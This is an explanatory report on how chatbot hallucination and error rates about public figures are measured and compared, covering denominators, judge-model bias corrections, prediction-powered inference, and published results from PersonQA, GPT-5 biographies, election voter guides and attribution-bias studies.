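In an invented test, two chatbots each receive 100 questions about politicians, such as which committee Ilka Torvan chairs. They may decline to answer. When they answer, they add details about the politician, so an answer contains ten claims on average.

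| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 4 | 30 |
| Claims in all answers | 960 | 700 |
| False claims | 48 | 42 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 36 | 28 |

These counts produce five different error rates:

| Error rate | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 16 ÷ 100 = 16% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
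| Wrong answers ÷ attempted questions | 16 ÷ 96 = 17% | 20 ÷ 70 = 29% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| False claims ÷ all claims | 48 ÷ 960 = 5% | 42 ÷ 700 = 6% |
| Answers with a false claim ÷ all answers | 36 ÷ 96 = 37.5% | 28 ÷ 70 = 40% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by all questions gives how often a question leads to a wrong answer. For a user who already has an answer and wonders whether to trust it, the rate over attempted questions is more relevant. A has a lower error rate than B on both measures. But when A doesn't answer correctly, it nearly always gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so its error rate over questions not answered correctly is twice B's.

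Abstentions can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot attempts 90 of 100 questions about majority politicians and 45 of 100 about Velian politicians, and gets nine wrong in each set. Its error rate over all questions is 9 percent for both groups. Over attempted questions, it is 10 percent for majority politicians and 20 percent for Velian politicians. If testers publish the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group, readers can calculate either rate.

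A low rate of false claims can still mean that many answers contain an error. If 2 percent of claims are false, each answer has 30 claims and errors occur independently, then:

> Share of answers with at least one false claim = 1 − 0.98³⁰ = about 45%

If 2 percent of claims are false and errors are independent, about 26 percent of answers with 15 claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors are seldom fully independent, because a chatbot that confuses two people will get several claims wrong at once. For answers with 30 claims, an average of 0.6 false claims per answer could mean that 60 percent of answers contain one false claim each, or that 2 percent of answers are entirely false.

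### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

One widely reported hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of what models know without web search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, taken from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a guide from Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test.

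Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this formula:

> Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The company also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led on both, with 79 percent accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12 percent divided by the 21 percent of questions it did not get right, or about 57 percent.

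Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives figures for two Google models on the same version of the test. The approximate numbers in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
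| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% | 46 |

Reading 57 percent as the share of questions that Claude gets wrong would overstate its errors almost fivefold. News reports make this kind of mistake. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) presents 4.2 percent, which is lower than the figure in the table, as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. It also reports that Carbon answers at least 45 percent of questions correctly, so the model can answer at most about 2.3 percent of all questions wrongly.

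A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gives no additional wrong answers. A model with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a rate of 20 percent. If it then correctly answers 30 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 50 percent, because the same 10 wrong answers are now half of the 20 questions it doesn't get right. A model that gives few correct answers can also have a low rate if it usually abstains. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in December, 8 percent.

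These rates can differ widely for the same model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September 2026, on the previous version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of questions correctly and attempted 93.4 percent. Its wrong answers came to about 24 percent of all questions, 25.5 percent of attempted questions and 73 percent of questions not answered correctly. Its hallucination rate was 9 points higher than Claude Fable 5's, but its share of wrong answers among all questions was less than 2 points higher. Its accuracy was also nearly 2 points higher, so the two models had the same net score.

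GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found only a modest gain in accuracy. Most of the drop must therefore have come from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partly correct answers.

A different weakness of the net score is that one correct answer cancels one wrong answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43 on the older test, although Argon answered 50 percent of questions correctly and 7 or 8 percent wrongly, and Astra answered 63 percent correctly and about 19 percent wrongly. Someone who asks about criminal records might reasonably count a wrong answer as five times as bad as a correct one is good. With that weighting, Claude Fable 5.2's current score would fall to about 19, and both Gemini models would score above 30.

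Scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent on the old version and 4 percent on the new one. The questions in both versions cover fields such as law, health and software, so neither version measures accuracy about people in particular. The questions in OpenAI's PersonQA are about public figures.

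### Measuring a gap between two groups

A *group gap* is the difference between the error rates for people from two groups. Suppose testers ask a chatbot one question about each of 200 majority politicians and 200 Velian politicians, and it gets 20 percent of the majority politicians and 28 percent of the Velians wrong. The gap is 8 percentage points, but another 200 people from each group would probably give a different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance:

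> Standard error of the gap = √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200 + 0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 200) = 0.0425
>
> 95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0425 = about 0 to 16 percentage points

If testers repeated the study many times with new samples, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. This result is compatible with a gap anywhere from almost zero to 16 points, so it would be wrong to report either that the chatbot treats both groups alike or that it is less accurate about Velians. With 800 people per group and the same error rates, the interval would run from about 4 to 12 points.

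Calculating an interval for the gap between the two groups is much better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. With 250 people in each group, the separate intervals would be 15 to 25 percent and 22 to 34 percent, which overlap, but the interval for the gap would be 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points, which excludes zero.

A small minority may not have 800 politicians. Testers can check more claims about each person instead, but those claims are not independent. In 200 biographies with 30 claims each, there are 6,000 claims. If errors within a biography have a correlation of just 0.1, the 6,000 claims provide about as much information as 1,540 independent ones:

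> 6,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) = about 1,540

A tester who ignored this would publish an interval about half as wide as it should be. One remedy is to resample whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews of 82 scientific papers, uses this method. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated their result. They did this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results. For biographies, testers would draw people at random and keep all the claims about each person together.

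### False gaps created by a judge model

A confidence interval covers only chance variation in the sample. It doesn't account for a judge model making different mistakes about different groups. In earlier tests, judge models sometimes disagreed about the same answers.

Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's claims are false for both groups, and the judge detects 90 percent of the false claims in each. It also wrongly flags some true claims as false: 5 percent of those about majority politicians and 12 percent of those about Velians, perhaps because it finds less evidence about Velians. For every 1,000 claims, it would report:

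| | Majority politicians | Velian politicians |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the judge detects | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| True claims that the judge flags as false | 45 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 198 |
| Reported error rate | 13.5% | 19.8% |

The judge has created a gap of 6.3 points where none exists. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. With 6,000 independent claims per group, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from 5 to 7.6 points.

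### Correcting the judge with hand-checked claims

Testers can detect this problem if people check a random sample of claims about each group. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives a detection rate (the share of false claims that the judge catches) and a false alarm rate (the share of true claims that it flags). Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses both rates, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. With the terms rearranged, it is:

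> Corrected rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)
>
> Majority politicians: (13.5 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 10%
>
> Velian politicians: (19.8 − 12) ÷ (90 − 12) = 10%

The false gap disappears only because the correction uses a separate false alarm rate for each group. If the testers pooled the hand-checked claims and used the average rate of 8.5 percent for everyone, the corrected error rates would be about 6 percent for the majority and 14 percent for Velians. The false gap would grow from 6.3 to almost 8 points.

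Researchers often have to assume that a judge's mistakes are similar across different kinds of material. In the study of peer reviews, people had checked the judge only on comparisons that involved AI reviews. The researchers applied the error rates from those checks to pairs of human reviews as well, which they called "a plausible but untested assumption". The assumption would be hard to defend in a comparison of ethnic groups, because testers need to detect whether the judge's mistakes differ between groups.

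Correcting for a judge's mistakes separately in each dataset requires enough hand-checked examples from each one. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether products and films that models recommend appear in a given catalogue, and makes a separate correction for each catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, people had labelled only three recommendations as missing. After the correction, three of the four error rates were below zero, which is impossible.

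The same could easily happen with biographies. If 2 percent of claims are false, a random sample of 250 claims per group will contain about five false ones, too few to estimate a detection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the hand-checked sample adaptively to shorten the confidence interval. People should also check the claims before seeing the judge's verdict. The recommendation study's labelling form showed the verdict, which probably drew the human labels towards the judge's.

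A weak judge also makes the corrected error rate less reliable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a judge flags 60 percent of false claims and 40 percent of true ones, the correction divides by the difference, 20 percentage points, so an error of 1 point in the reported rate becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

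*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) also combines a small hand-checked sample with many judge verdicts, but it doesn't require separate detection and false alarm rates. It starts with the error rate that people found in the sample, then uses the judge to estimate whether the sample was unusual:

> Estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other claims − judge's rate in the sample)

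Suppose people check 500 claims about Velian politicians and find that 11 percent are false. The judge flags 21 percent of the same claims, and 19.8 percent of another 6,000 that nobody has checked by hand. The 500 claims therefore seem to contain slightly more errors than the other 6,000. Basic PPI sets λ at 1, which gives 11 + (19.8 − 21), or 9.8 percent. The judge flags far too many claims, but this cancels out in the subtraction if it does so equally in both groups.

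A later version, PPI++, sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, which matters when the judge is poor. If the judge makes the mistakes described above and the claims are independent, the hand-checked sample alone would give an interval of about 2.6 points on either side of the estimate. Basic PPI would widen it to 3.1 points, because the judge makes more mistakes than there are false claims. With λ at about 0.4, PPI++ would narrow it to 2.2 points and estimate the error rate at 10.5 percent.

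Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested an extension of PPI++ on biographies of 524 computer scientists that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. They wanted to estimate how often a biography was consistent with a known fact about its subject. They had 250 trusted labels and could buy cheaper verdicts from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, with one to three copies of the model debating for up to two rounds. Their method decides which verdicts to buy and how much weight to give each.

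In 500,000 simulated trials, the new method's estimates were more accurate at every budget than those from the trusted labels alone or from PPI++. At the largest budgets, its 95 percent intervals contained the right value only about 94 percent of the time, but this shortfall did not occur when the number of trusted labels grew with the budget. In a separate experiment on mathematical proofs, giving the judge more time to reason made its verdicts more accurate but did not remove its systematic bias, whereas PPI did.

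However, the trusted labels for the biographies came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written them, rather than from people. Each label was the majority vote of five judgments by the model. Earlier research had found that this voting method agreed with human annotators more than 95 percent of the time, but the correction can't remove a mistake that Gemini makes both when writing a biography and when judging it. The test also started from a list of known facts rather than from the claims in each biography. If a biography of Torvan included the invented conviction, and no fact on the list concerned her trial, the test would probably not count the conviction as an error.

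## How often are chatbots wrong about public figures?

Published error rates for chatbots' answers about public figures range from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. The lowest rates come from models that wrote biographies of notable people with web search on. The highest come from short questions given to models from early 2025 and from questions about the 2026 American elections.

### PersonQA

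When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which describes the model's safety tests. Several of OpenAI's cards included PersonQA, a set of questions about people with answers taken from publicly available facts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports the share of questions each model answered correctly and a hallucination rate, which here appears to mean the share it answered wrongly. The card compares o3 and the smaller o4-mini with an earlier model, o1. Anand (2025), in *The Un-leaderboard*, lists the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4.5, a large model that, unlike the other three, does not reason at length before it answers.

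| Model | Released | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that both published figures are shares of all the questions. The card doesn't state the denominator, but the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions that OpenAI has published for SimpleQA, a general-knowledge test, add up to 100 percent. The models probably answered PersonQA without web search. The same card reports that o3 answered 49 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly, close to the 54 percent OpenAI later reported for it with search off.

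Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1, and left 29 fewer unanswered. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. The figures fit that explanation. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, it got about 41 percent of the additional ones right, which is plausible for questions o1 skipped because they were hard. But OpenAI found that the effect was much smaller on SimpleQA, and said it needed more research to understand why.

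o4-mini did poorly because smaller models store less knowledge about the world, and OpenAI expected it to do worse. GPT-4.5 had the highest accuracy of the four models and the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it attempted, so the newest model was not the most reliable in early 2025. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini.

### Biographies by GPT-5 and its predecessors

In its section on hallucinations, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported error rates for biographies instead of PersonQA scores. OpenAI took the biography requests from the FActScore test but checked the answers differently. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each biography. Other copies received the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The error rate is the share of claims marked false.

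OpenAI published the results as two charts, one for models without web search and one for models with it:

| Model | False claims, search off | False claims, search on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | Not charted |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | Not charted |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

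The "thinking" models reason before they answer, and gpt-5-main is the fast model that handled most ChatGPT questions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a second set of results, which differ from the first by about a percentage point. With search off and the reasoning models set to high effort, GPT-5 made false claims 2.8 percent of the time, o3 23.5 percent and o4-mini 38.7 percent.

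OpenAI correctly emphasised that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, but o3 was an unusually weak model to compare it with. The older GPT-4o had an error rate of only 5.6 percent without search, and its replacement, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse. Biographies written by the fast version of ChatGPT with search off had therefore not become more accurate.

An error rate can be a poor measure of a model's knowledge, as the two smaller reasoning models show. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent of questions correctly and o4-mini 24 percent, so their knowledge was about equal. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1 percent and got 75 percent wrong. The same tendency to withhold answers probably explains why the error rates of their biographies differed tenfold, but the charts don't give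 the number of claims per biography, so they don't show how much the newer models left out.

A rate of 1 percent is also close to the limit of what a judge model can measure. If o3 wrongly flagged one true claim in 200, its mistakes would account for about half of that rate. OpenAI compared a similar judge, which it used on everyday ChatGPT conversations, with people who checked the same claims, and the two agreed on 75 percent of them. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding comes from the company whose models were being tested, and it covers a different set of questions.

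These biography rates are more than a year old and come from one company. Anand listed the accuracy scores that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published by August 2025. PersonQA was the only test on the list devoted to people, and only OpenAI had reported it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, measured hallucination with SimpleQA, which covers all kinds of subjects. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports figures for GPT-5.2 on prompts that imitate everyday conversations.

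### LGBTQIA+ politicians in Ireland and India

In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 114 participants in India and Ireland to find out which openly LGBTQIA+ people had been elected to various offices, and recorded what the participants found. Fifty-nine used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a model without web search, and 55 used Google. They had up to two hours and could word their own queries, whereas company tests use fixed questions and no human users.

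| Office | Correct with ChatGPT | Correct with Google |
|---|---|---|
| India: state assemblies | 3 of 25 (12%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| India: national parliament | 12 of 25 (48%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| India: village councils | 0 of 25 (0%) | 21 of 25 (84%) |
| Ireland: county councils | 0 of 34 (0%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Ireland: lower house of parliament | 1 of 34 (3%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Ireland: European Parliament | 1 of 34 (3%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
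| Ireland: prime minister or deputy | 8 of 34 (24%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

UCD's announcement, *ChatGPT's LGBTQIA+-related answers up to 84% less accurate than Google searches* (2025), reports the largest gap, 84 percentage points, as a percentage. The gap was that large on two of the Indian questions, but on one of them ChatGPT gave no correct answers, which would make it 100 percent less accurate than Google.

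Many of the Indian answers were plainly false. ChatGPT told 16 participants that India had never elected an openly LGBTQIA+ member of a state assembly, but Shabnam Mausi Bano, a transgender woman, represented the Sohagpur constituency from 1998 to 2003. It gave another six participants invented names. When asked about village councils, it told 15 participants that there had been no such members or that no data existed, and gave ten either invented names or the names of activists who had never stood for election.

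ChatGPT's best result, on a question about openly LGBTQIA+ members of India's national parliament, may owe more to luck than to knowledge. There were none, and ChatGPT said so in 12 of 25 replies, but it gave much the same answer about the state assemblies, where it was wrong. In most of the other 13 replies about parliament, it described heterosexual politicians as LGBTQIA+, and in one it invented a member.

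The Irish results are harder to read as error rates because many of the failures were abstentions, so a score of 0 percent correct doesn't mean that every answer was false. ChatGPT named no county councillors. It referred participants to government websites, news outlets and LGBTQIA+ organisations instead, and gave similar advice on the other three questions. It also gave some false answers. It told some participants that a member of parliament who speaks up for gender and sexual minorities belonged to one himself, though he has never said so, and told another that a heterosexual member of the European Parliament was a lesbian. The first mistake resembles the role error about the whistleblower Brian Hood.

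The researchers then interviewed 23 participants. Only 2 of the 11 who had used ChatGPT checked their answers elsewhere, compared with 10 of the 12 who had used Google. Several believed what ChatGPT had told them about named politicians. One said, "Previously I thought [redacted] was a straight [person]." Another cited a politician's long hair, lack of a beard and marital problems as support for a false label. Participants praised ChatGPT for giving a single, detailed answer, while Google users complained about having to compare websites.

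That complaint partly explains the difference in checking, because people who use a search engine have to read several pages to get an answer and so do some checking along the way. The study also interviewed few people. They were volunteers, nearly all in their twenties, university-educated and mostly liberal. Jacob and colleagues argue that false answers were persuasive because they matched what participants already believed about growing acceptance of LGBTQIA+ people. The interviews support this for some participants, but the study had no group with the opposite view, so it can't show that this agreement, rather than ChatGPT's confident style, was the cause.

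Marco Bastos, one of the researchers, expects the problem to outlast GPT-3.5, because people check less as they come to see a tool as more accurate. That depends on how much less they check and how much rarer the errors become, and the study measured neither. An updated study would need to use current chatbots with web search on and save the transcripts. Jacob and colleagues weren't allowed to collect participants' prompts, so they couldn't tell whether an error came from the chatbot or from a bad question. Coders should also separate false answers from abstentions. The comparison group may need to change, because Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its links. To test trust, the study would have to show some participants an answer known to be false and count how many noticed the error.

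### Candidates in the 2026 American elections

Two reviews from 2026 cover American politics and chatbots in current use. For the more specific one, the *Washington Post*'s *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six popular chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the resulting guides.

Every American voter has a House of Representatives race on the midterm ballot, and the candidates depend on the voter's congressional district. About 41 percent of the chatbot's guides named the right district for the address, about 11 percent named a wrong one, and 48 percent didn't name one. Guides that named a district were therefore wrong 22 percent of the time, and pointed those voters to candidates who weren't on their ballot.

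The 48 percent figure therefore measures how often information was missing. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) nevertheless appeared under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate." The distinction between missing and wrong information also matters when comparing chatbots. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but mainly because they usually named no district.

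Some guides were also wrong about the candidates. For an address in Wyoming, Claude presented the US Senate race as Curt Meier against Ana Cordova. In fact, Meier was seeking re-election as state treasurer, and Cordova was running to head the state's schools. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and said that Congressman Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Alexa wrongly listed Senator Chuck Schumer's seat as up for election, and ChatGPT added a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. These are individual examples, and the 22 percent figure covers only districts, so it isn't an error rate for claims about candidates.

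Schaul and Duncan traced some of the mistakes to websites that AI tools had largely written. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop." The owner corrected the page after the reporters contacted him.

Amazon said that it had found the cause of Alexa's errors, and it stopped Alexa from making voter guides. It also said that Alexa is designed to use established sources such as the Associated Press. OpenAI said that it fixes problems when it learns of them and that ChatGPT shows its sources so that users can judge them. OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Google said that its systems automatically check claims about elections against trusted data, but it didn't explain how the claim about Hoyer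 got past those checks. Microsoft said that it was looking into the results, Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't reply. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*, which also has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity.

Estimates of how many people use AI to look up election information differ widely. In a survey that Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans said they had done so. Wilkins cites a late-October Pew Research Center survey in which 8 percent of voters said they had used a chatbot for this.

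The second review, by the company Forum AI, found factual errors more often but is less informative about politicians. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about politics, health, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. For Grok the figure was nearly 52 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Experts judged all of the more than 12,500 answers, one of them writes in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*.

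Forum AI's election questions weren't limited to candidates and officeholders, so the 36 percent can't be read as an error rate for politicians either. In the same study, 90 percent of election answers failed, but answers could fail for political bias or poor choice of sources as well as for false claims. An entirely true answer could fail because it cited a foreign state broadcaster.

### Why the rates run from 1 percent to half

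Set side by side, the main results differ in almost everything that could affect an error rate:

| Result | Date | Web search | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini on PersonQA | April 2025 | Probably off | 48% | Questions |
| o3 on biographies | August 2025 | Off | 24.2% | Claims |
| gpt-5-thinking on biographies | August 2025 | On | 1.0% | Claims |
| Four chatbots on elections | May 2026 | Not stated | 36% | Answers with at least one error |
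| Six chatbots on voter guides | October 2026 | On | 22% | Guides that named a district |

OpenAI's biography charts isolate the effect of web search, because the requests and the judge stay the same. Search cut o3's hallucination rate from 24.2 to 5.7 percent and o4-mini's from 37.7 to 5.1 percent. The models with the highest rates without search improved the most, and with search, the small o4-mini did as well as o3.

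But search helps only if it finds good pages. The people in the FActScore test all have Wikipedia articles, while a first-time candidate for a state office may have only a campaign site and an entry in an AI-written voter guide. A chatbot with search can then repeat the guide's mistakes. This may be why the newest chatbots made basic errors about races in Wyoming and Georgia even though they could search the web.

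The 2023 FActScore results and the Irish results both suggest that models without search, too, are more accurate about people who have been written about more. In the Irish results, eight of ChatGPT's ten correct answers named Leo Varadkar, who had led the government, and none named a county councillor.

Biographies are also difficult requests in themselves. OpenAI tested the same models on LongFact's questions about general concepts and about particular people, places and things. With search off, 2.3 percent of o4-mini's claims about concepts were false, compared with 9.6 percent of its claims about particular people, places and things and 37.7 percent of its claims in biographies. For gpt-5-thinking the three rates were 1.1, 1.4 and 3.7 percent. Biographies consist largely of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. PersonQA is harder still in one respect, because its direct questions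 don't let a model choose which facts to mention. OpenAI also chose PersonQA to draw out hallucinations, so its questions are unlikely to be typical of what users ask.

A model's error rate can depend on whether the test counts wrong claims or answers that contain a major error. On prompts that resemble everyday ChatGPT conversations, with search on, OpenAI found that 12.7 percent of o3's claims were wrong and 22 percent of its answers contained a major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the two rates were almost equal, at 4.5 and 4.8 percent. AIgazine's figures for the same GPT-5 model on conversation-like prompts, from the time of the GPT-5.2 card, were 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of answers. Since the model was the same, the drop in the claim rate and the rise in the answer rate must reflect a change in the test.

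Testers also have to decide how bad an answer must be to count as wrong. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting procedures, not candidates, in June 2026. In English, 6 percent of the answers were inaccurate. The figure rises to 12 percent if outdated answers are included, and to 29 percent if answers that left out something a voter would need are also included.

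Forum AI's 36 percent is a share of whole answers, so it may be closer to the biography results than it looks. If each election answer contained ten claims and errors were independent, a false-claim rate of about 4.4 percent would put an error in 36 percent of the answers. OpenAI measured a similar rate, 3.7 percent, for gpt-5-thinking's biographies with search off.

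## Are chatbots more often wrong about people from some groups?

Several tests have found that models are less accurate about people from particular groups, but few compare people who are equally well known. The strongest evidence is a 2026 test of quotations, in which nearly all of the 11 models identified white authors more often than similarly prominent authors of other races. Some tests have found models more accurate about men, and others have found them more accurate about women. Gaps between regions of the world are easy to confuse with gaps between languages.

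### Founders, Nobel winners and Oscar winners

In 2024 Rhue and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who founded each start-up on a list from *Forbes* magazine, who won the Nobel Prize in a given subject and year, and who won the Oscar for best actor or best actress in a given year. They asked each question five times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is.

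Their main measure was the miss rate, the share of answers without the right name. It is the sum of two other measures: the hallucination rate, which here means the share of answers that gave a wrong name, and the share in which the model declined to answer. At the lowest temperature, the miss rates were:

| Question | GPT-3.5, women | GPT-3.5, men | GPT-4, women | GPT-4, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
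| Company founders | 94.0% | 95.0% | 60.9% | 65.8% |
| Oscar winners | 37.5% | 29.2% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Nobel winners | 24.1% | 35.2% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

GPT-3.5 missed more women among the Oscar winners and more men among the Nobel winners. GPT-4 missed few winners of either prize, so both gaps shrank. The Oscar gap was small enough to be chance, and the Nobel gap was statistically significant only at the lowest temperature. GPT-3.5 missed nearly all the founders, too many for a gender gap to show, while GPT-4 found a larger share of the women than of the men, by about 5 percentage points.

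However, GPT-4 was more likely to give a wrong name when a company's founder was a woman, even though the miss rate was lower for women. GPT-3.5 always named someone as the founder, but GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, and it did so more often when the founder was a man.

The false names sometimes shifted credit from women to men. Women had founded more than half of the law and policy companies on the list, but only about 20 percent of the names the models gave for that field were women's. When a model listed several founders for one company, most of the additional names were men's. In the Nobel answers, however, women appeared about twice as often among GPT-4's false names as among the real winners. In physics, this was because GPT-4 kept wrongly naming Marie Curie.

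Both models are now obsolete, and women are only about 5 percent of Nobel winners, so the miss rate for women is based on a few dozen people. The study is still a reason not to expect the same gender gap on every kind of question.

### Who gets credit for a quotation

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could name the author of a quotation. They built two datasets from a collection of 500,000 quotations in which 82 percent of the authors were white and 64 percent were men. One has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, divided equally among white, Black, Asian and Latino authors. In both datasets, the average number of Google search results per author is almost the same for each group.

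The researchers gave each quotation to 11 models without web search and asked who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7 percent of the quotations in the first dataset and 22.6 percent in the second, and most other models did worse.

Every model was most accurate for white men. In the first dataset, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 percentage points more likely to attribute a quotation to the right person when it came from a white man than when it came from someone in any other group. The models were consistently least accurate for Black women. In the second dataset, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 points more accurate for white authors than for Black authors. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for white authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

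When asked directly for the author of quotations in the first dataset, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name in about 60 percent of its answers and named nobody for about 13 percent of the quotations, so most of its failures were false claims.

Abstentions account for a larger share of the racial gap than of the failures as a whole. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 8.9 percent of white authors' quotations and 14.3 percent of Black authors'. That 5.4-point difference is about half of the 10-point accuracy gap, and the rest must come from more wrong names for Black authors. For Claude, abstentions explain about a third of the gap. Berman and colleagues did not report the race or gender of the people the models wrongly named, so their results can't show whether the models tend to credit Black women's words to white men.

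Leaving authors out was much more common when the question did not ask for a name. The researchers also asked each model to summarise briefly the context in which a quotation was written. GPT-5.1 could identify a quotation by the novelist Alice Walker when asked for its author, but described the context without mentioning her. It did name a similarly famous author in answer to the same kind of request. The table gives the share of answers that named nobody:

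| Model and request | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, asked for the author | 8.9% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.1, asked for the context | 47.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, asked for the author | 11.9% | 15.8% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, asked for the context | 54.4% | 65.6% | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Averaged over all 11 models, answers about context left out the author's name 15 percentage points more often for Black women than for white men. Authors whom chatbots regularly leave out get less credit, but these omissions are not factual errors, and Berman and colleagues do not say that an answer about context has to name the author.

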